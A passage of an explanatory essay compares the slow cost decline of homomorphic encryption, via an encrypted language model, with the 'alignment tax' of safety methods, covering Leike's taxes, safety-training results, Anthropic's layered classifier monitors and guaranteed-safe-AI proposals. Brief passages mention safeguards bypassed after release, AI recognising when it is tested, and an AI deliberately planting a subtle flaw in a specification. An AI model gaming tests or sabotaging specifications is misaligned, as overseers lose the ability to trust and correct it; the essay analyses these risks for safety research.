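Belfort plans to release Bel-1, a model with 27 billion weights designed for encrypted computing, in 2027. Faisal reports that it will have fewer and wider layers, which should reduce the number of steps that must run one after another. Bel-2 is to have 70 billion weights. De Poorter (2026), Belfort's chief executive, writes in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that dedicated hardware "aims to make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029".

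A company's own GPUs are a more expensive baseline than a hosted service because they often stand idle. If a company kept its GPUs a hundredth as busy as a hosting service does, its cost would be around $18 per million tokens, and Bel-0's estimated price would have to fall 20-fold to match it. If the GPUs were a tenth as busy, the cost would be $1.80 and the price would have to fall 200-fold. To match these costs in three years, the price would have to fall 2.7-fold a year in the first case and almost sixfold a year in the second.

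At the 1.7-fold yearly rate estimated earlier for CKKS bootstrapping, better software and newer chips would give a 5-fold improvement over three years. Dedicated chips would have to supply another factor of 4 in the easier case and 40 in the harder one. The factor of 4 seems possible, given Intel's figures for Heracles, but the price also has to cover designing and manufacturing the chips, and Belfort would have to finish them in time.

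As of early December 2026, there was no known independent assessment of the 2029 target, but some researchers have described obstacles to it. Chen (2025) argues that published speed-ups for FHE accelerators exclude the time spent fetching data from storage, because they assume all data is already in the device's fast memory. With 45 GB of evaluation keys per user, a service with many occasional users would have to fetch keys constantly. Kun also expects key sizes to remain a problem, and expects GPUs and TPUs to reach production before specialised chips.

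Belfort describes most of Bel-0's limits as well-known engineering problems, though it counts speed, model size and cost as research challenges. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, a 2026 conference tutorial by Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, still presents the whole subject as an emerging research area with open questions. Belfort has a commercial reason to be optimistic, since it sells encrypted computing and would build the hardware. Its published limits and working demonstration make its claims about current speed credible, but they are weak evidence about the price of chips it has not yet made.

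The forecast concerns models small enough for companies to run themselves. Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024, and Belfort acknowledges that it falls far short of today's frontier models in reasoning and knowledge. Frontier models also do much of their best work by generating long chains of reasoning or acting as agents for hours. At 1.7 tokens per second, Bel-0 would take almost a week to complete a million-token task, even if its context were long enough.

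## What the case suggests about costly alignment methods

Few developers would choose an alignment method that multiplied the price of every token by 2,000, as encryption does for Bel-0. AI safety researchers call the extra cost of an aligned AI system, compared with an unaligned one, the alignment tax. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano used it to mean the competence or intelligence he would give up by insisting on an AI that robustly tried to do what he wanted.

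markovial notes in *Alignment Tax* that the word "tax" can mislead, because the cost includes developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to so high that aligning a system would take away all its performance. Between these extremes, Christiano thought people could find the will to bear the tax or researchers could reduce it. A reader's summary under Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* counts policy work and coordination between developers as ways to make the tax easier to bear.

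Work on FHE has gone almost entirely into reducing its overhead. Apple is a rare example of someone making others accept that overhead, since it requires caller-identification companies to run encrypted lookups if they want the live feature on iPhones.

### Performance, development and delay

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, distinguishes three costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

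- A performance tax means that the aligned model does worse at something its users want.
- A development tax is the money and effort that go into aligning the model, including researchers, computing and human feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a capable model and having an aligned version ready for release.

Leike measures the performance tax as the percentage of extra computing an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. A model that always has to write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. By this measure, the tax of encryption is about 6,900% for Bel-0, which runs 70 times slower than the same model unencrypted, and about 400,000% for Kun's fraud detector.

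FHE also has a development tax, because it needs its own libraries and compilers, and most projects need cryptographers, who are scarce. Its time-to-deployment tax has been even larger. Belfort put an encrypted language model online 17 years after Gentry's proof, and banks that are allowed to buy only certified products are still waiting for a standard.

For comparison, Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it started from. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and OpenAI later reduced this to three by reusing data and code. Leike thought that even a 10% loss of performance from alignment might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. He mentions that OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards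 than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and that these rivals then spread more widely, though the products also differed in other ways.

Alignment can also make a product better. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. FHE has no such advantage, because a program run on encrypted data can at best return the same answer it would give on unencrypted data.

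### What alignment costs today

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report one of the largest taxes measured recently. They further trained s1.1-32B, a model already trained to reason at length, on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. One set, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning, while the other, DirectRefusal, contained a short fixed thought followed by a refusal.

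| Model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning performance by more than reasoning training had raised it. The development tax was tiny, since the safety training took ten minutes on eight GPUs. Losing reasoning performance doesn't always make a model safer. For another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain reduced the score on one reasoning test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

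More careful methods reduce performance less. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance doesn't drop, and proposes a training method meant to avoid it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an average loss of 2 to 4 percentage points from building alignment into a model's initial training. In *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), safety tuning raised four small models' scores on a truthfulness test by 9 to 14 points. Their average change on the other four tests ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.3.

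Anthropic has measured how much extra computing one of its safeguards needs, which makes it easier to compare with FHE. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that watch conversations and block attempts to get help with weapons. They protect against misuse, so they are not strictly an alignment method. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased computing by 23.7% and the next by about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version's extra computing, together with a refusal rate of 0.38%, had limited how far the system could be deployed.

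The saving in compute came mostly from examining only suspicious conversations closely. A detector that needs very little compute reads numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. If it finds something suspicious, a classifier that needs more compute checks the conversation. The detector can raise many false alarms because an alarm doesn't lead directly to a refusal. The new system flags only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of attacks nobody found a single technique that got full answers to all eight test questions.

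An FHE server can't save work this way, because it isn't allowed to detect which inputs need more processing. Bel-0's overhead of 6,900% is about 290 times the first classifier's and nearly 7,000 times the second's. But none of these alignment and safety methods comes with a proof, and even after 1,700 hours without a complete success, an attack that nobody has tried might still work.

### From a proof to a product

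The history of FHE suggests an argument about alignment methods that do come with a proof:

1. A proof that a method exists does not limit what it costs to use.
2. Buyers pay for a guarantee only where it is worth more to them than the extra cost.
3. Weaker and cheaper methods take most of the remaining uses.
4. Proving that an alignment method exists may therefore change little about which AI systems people build.

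This is a hypothesis to test, not a view taken from Christiano or Leike.

FHE clearly supports the claim that proving a method possible doesn't limit how much computation it needs. Gentry's theorem left the exponent of the overhead open. Three years after cryptographers proved that overhead need only grow polylogarithmically, a client encrypting one AES block with FHE still waited over two billion times as long as on an ordinary processor.

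Program obfuscation takes even more computation than FHE. It hides a program's code, rather than its data, by scrambling the program so that anyone can run it on ordinary inputs but nobody can understand it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explains in *Obfuscation* (2026) that a 2001 result ruled out the ideal form. Cryptographers then spent about twenty years on a weaker goal, making the scrambled versions of any two programs with the same behaviour indistinguishable. They can now do this under reasonable assumptions, but the running time is more than λ¹⁰, where λ is the security parameter. For λ = 100 that is 10²⁰ steps, or about 3,000 years at a billion steps per second, ignoring constants. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) puts the real time at longer than the lifetime of the universe.

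The same post describes a newer design, diamond iO, which is much faster but still infeasible. It relies on assumptions that cryptographers have tested far less. Developers of provable alignment methods could face a similar choice between a guarantee that requires too much computation and one that requires less but depends on a less-tested assumption.

Gentry's proof gave cryptographers a working design to improve, and the time per encrypted bit has since fallen by a factor of roughly 90 billion for large batches. A proof that an alignment method exists could attract similar effort, so the fourth step of the argument is plausible for the first years after a proof but much less plausible for the long run.

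The record is less clear on whether buyers weigh the guarantee against its price. Google's and Apple's use of it for small, fixed lookups is consistent with that, but companies also leave cryptographic protocols with little overhead unused because they see little demand, lack experts or want an official standard first. An alignment method that barely reduced performance could meet the same obstacles. Customers would also tend to undervalue it, because much of the harm from a misaligned system could fall on people who aren't the developer's customers.

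When overhead is as high as FHE's, willingness to pay hardly matters. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on computing, a 1% tax would cost $10 million a year and a 23.7% tax would cost $237 million. A 2,000-fold increase would bring its computing bill to $2 trillion a year, which no company could pay, however much it valued the guarantee.

Cheaper substitutes have taken business from FHE, most visibly where Apple and Google send demanding AI requests to protected hardware. Alignment already has cheaper methods too, including classifiers, training on human feedback and testing before release. If someone breaks into protected hardware, some users lose their privacy, but the companies can replace the hardware or stop relying on it. A badly aligned AI, by contrast, might behave well in every test and fail only later, when its mistakes are harder to reverse. Buyers may still choose the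 cheaper method because they would see no difference in ordinary use.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Alignment proposals that require mathematical proof are the most likely to carry an overhead like FHE's. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI's actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a firm numerical bound, that the AI meets the specification.

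One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, the specification sets an upper limit on the risk, and an AI checks each requested sequence against that limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't replace such a guarantee. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing is especially unreliable for an AI that recognises when it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the field with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within ten years. Better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

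They grade verifiers from 0 to 10, and a strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. They acknowledge that this imposes "a very high burden" even for fairly simple properties of ordinary software, because it takes highly specialised labour.

Neural networks are also hard to verify because of their non-linear units. Suppose one unit outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and another outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. If x lies between −1 and 1, the sum of the two outputs is never more than 1. A verifier that bounds each unit separately can only prove that the sum is at most 2, because each output can reach 1. It can prove the tighter bound by treating positive and negative x as separate cases, but a network with 300 such units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, more than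 the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical verifiers avoid most of these cases, but a language model like Llama 3 8B has hundreds of thousands of non-linear units for every token.

The proof also depends on the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is only 37% over 1,000 steps. Raising it to 99% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. An AI agent that works for days would need a far more accurate world model than an AI that screens DNA orders.

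The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that proof effort "has historically scaled poorly with system size". She cites seL4, the small core of an operating system, as a success because it withstood sustained attacks, even when running on a helicopter. Its developers needed about 20 person-years to verify fewer than 10,000 lines of code. By contrast, she reports that an AI model rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics program by itself, which would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Proving 16,000 lines correct at seL4's rate would take over 30 person-years, if the effort grew only in proportion to length.

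In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, written in 2010, Christiano proposed running an untrusted AI under FHE and decrypting its output only if it passed an automatic safety check. This method would directly incur FHE's overhead.

### The advocates' replies

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that developers have a reason to skip any safety measure with a high tax, but argue that much of the cost of guaranteed safety could be spread over many systems. Once researchers have good specifications and efficient verification tools, each new AI would cost much less to verify, whereas thorough testing has to be repeated for every model.

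FHE does not rule this out, because encryption adds computation to every operation, however many people use the service, while a proof about a finished model is needed only once. If the proof cost $100 million and the model answered 100 billion requests, it would add a tenth of a cent to the cost of each. But some of the proposed designs check individual outputs before anyone acts on them, and those checks would add a cost to every use. Developers also update their models frequently, so the cost of each proof would be spread over fewer requests.

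Another reply is that AI could do the specialised work. An AI that searches for proofs doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a program of a few hundred lines of code can check any proof it finds. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training such a system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it learns little about the outside world.

Ammann accepts that a direct proof about a neural network controlling a power grid may be infeasible, and hopes to use certificates instead. A certificate is a small mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. For example, if a system halves a number x at every step, x² always falls to a quarter of its previous value. This proves, without a simulation, that x approaches zero from any starting point. For complicated systems, a second neural network can learn a suitable quantity, and a verifier then checks that the quantity keeps falling.

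ARIA's programme has nevertheless moved towards narrower tasks. Its original aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple names a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration.

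Like the tasks companies use FHE for, a firewall does one fixed job, and its designers can say exactly what counts as a failure. The change of plan is only weak evidence that verification costs too much, because ARIA gives other reasons for the change. AI progress had outpaced the programme's schedule, and ARIA expected general-purpose models to supply the abilities it had planned to develop itself. It moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for verification.

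### How alignment differs from encryption

FHE has had an exact specification since the beginning. Anyone who proposes a faster scheme can check that it decrypts to the right answer and try to prove that an adversary can't tell the encryptions of two messages apart. Thousands of people could therefore work separately on making FHE faster and agree on what counted as progress.

Alignment has no such definition. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure might match human judgement well in normal situations but fail when a capable AI searches for ways to satisfy it. Even an exact definition can leave out something important. CKKS, for example, met the usual definition of secrecy but could still leak its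 key. Alignment looks harder than FHE in this respect, because researchers may spend years making the wrong property easier to prove.

Who benefits also differs. A hospital that encrypts its scans protects its patients even if every other hospital sends scans in readable form, while a developer who aligns its own AI remains exposed to everyone else's. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster that affects everybody, and that a costly method would remove this risk. If nobody uses it, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. The chance falls to 7.8% if one developer uses it and to 2% if four do. Partial adoption helps the world, but a developer that uses the method gets only a small part of the protection.

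On the other hand, fewer organisations would have to adopt an alignment method. Thousands of companies would have to replace working systems to adopt FHE. Only a handful of developers build the most capable AI models, and Dalrymple and colleagues want to require guarantees only above some threshold of risk or capability.

A serious failure would also harm those developers, so they have a stronger motive to pay for alignment than a cloud company has to encrypt its customers' data. If a developer worth $500 billion believes that a method would reduce its own chance of ruin by one percentage point, the method is worth $5 billion to it. That would easily cover a 23.7% increase in a $1 billion computing bill, but not a 2,000-fold increase. This holds only if the developer takes the risk seriously and doesn't expect a rival to cause the same disaster anyway.

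A law could require every developer to use a costly alignment method, so that using it wouldn't put any of them at a disadvantage. Leike thinks companies in a highly competitive market can't bear large alignment taxes unless someone enforces the same alignment standards on all of them. Governments already impose demanding safety rules on aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. A legal requirement would still need an affordable method and a way to test compliance. It would also have to apply in every country with a capable developer, and ARIA has become less hopeful about international agreement of that kind.

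The choice of FHE as the example may be the weakest part of the argument. FHE is famous partly because it has remained slow for so long, so it can't show how often a proof of possibility leads to a practical method. Buterin compares obfuscation today with SNARKs in 2010. SNARKs are short proofs that a computer ran a program correctly, and cryptographers have since made them efficient enough for routine use on blockchains. The extra compute needed for Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to 1% in about a year, although no one had proved beforehand that this was possible. A fair estimate would take a list of possibility proofs, chosen without knowing how they turned out, and count how many led to practical methods and how quickly.

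### Seventeen years of work in two

Because AI is progressing quickly, how soon a method's cost falls matters as much as how far it falls. Dalrymple told ARIA in November 2025 that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He added that the programme needed to have an impact sooner because there was less time before AI changes society.

If an alignment method were proved possible today and its cost fell as slowly as that of FHE, the method would reach Bel-0's stage in 2043. To get there in two years, researchers would have to work 8.5 times as fast, and the method would still be thousands of times too expensive for most uses.

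AI could supply some of that speed. Models have already produced new results in lattice cryptography, and Buterin describes a hopeful scenario in which "smart people (and bots)" remove the bottlenecks in obfuscation one after another. But adding researchers would not have sped up some of the work on FHE. Intel took about five years to get from DARPA's chip programme to a working demonstration of Heracles. If manufacturing, testing and similar tasks that AI can't shorten took five of the 17 years, doing the other twelve years' work ten times faster would still leave a total of more than six years.

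The early gains in FHE depended much less on new hardware. The time to refresh one bit fell from 30 minutes to 13 milliseconds in about seven years, mostly through better mathematics and software. Research moving ten times as fast would make the same progress in a little over eight months. AI labour might therefore reduce a new method's overhead by several orders of magnitude within two years, if the remaining improvements don't depend on special chips.

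Developers could also use an expensive method selectively. Leike argues that AI systems doing alignment research could bear a much higher tax because they don't have to compete for customers. If such research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to only 11%. He thinks an overhead of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable. But at 2,000 times the normal price, as with Bel-0, the research would cost 20 times as much as developing the next system, and at Bel-0's 70-fold slowdown, a week's work would take 16 months.

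AI is most useful for research where a computer can check the results. ARIA points out that a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This makes AI well suited to searching for proofs that take less work and for faster verifiers. People still have to judge whether a specification describes what they want, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help there too, by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates conflict.

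Ammann cautions that how much AI can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. As proofs become easier to produce, she expects that people will most need to check the specifications and assumptions behind them. If an AI introduced a subtle mistake into a specification, accidentally or deliberately, it could then produce any number of correct proofs that an unsafe system satisfies that specification.
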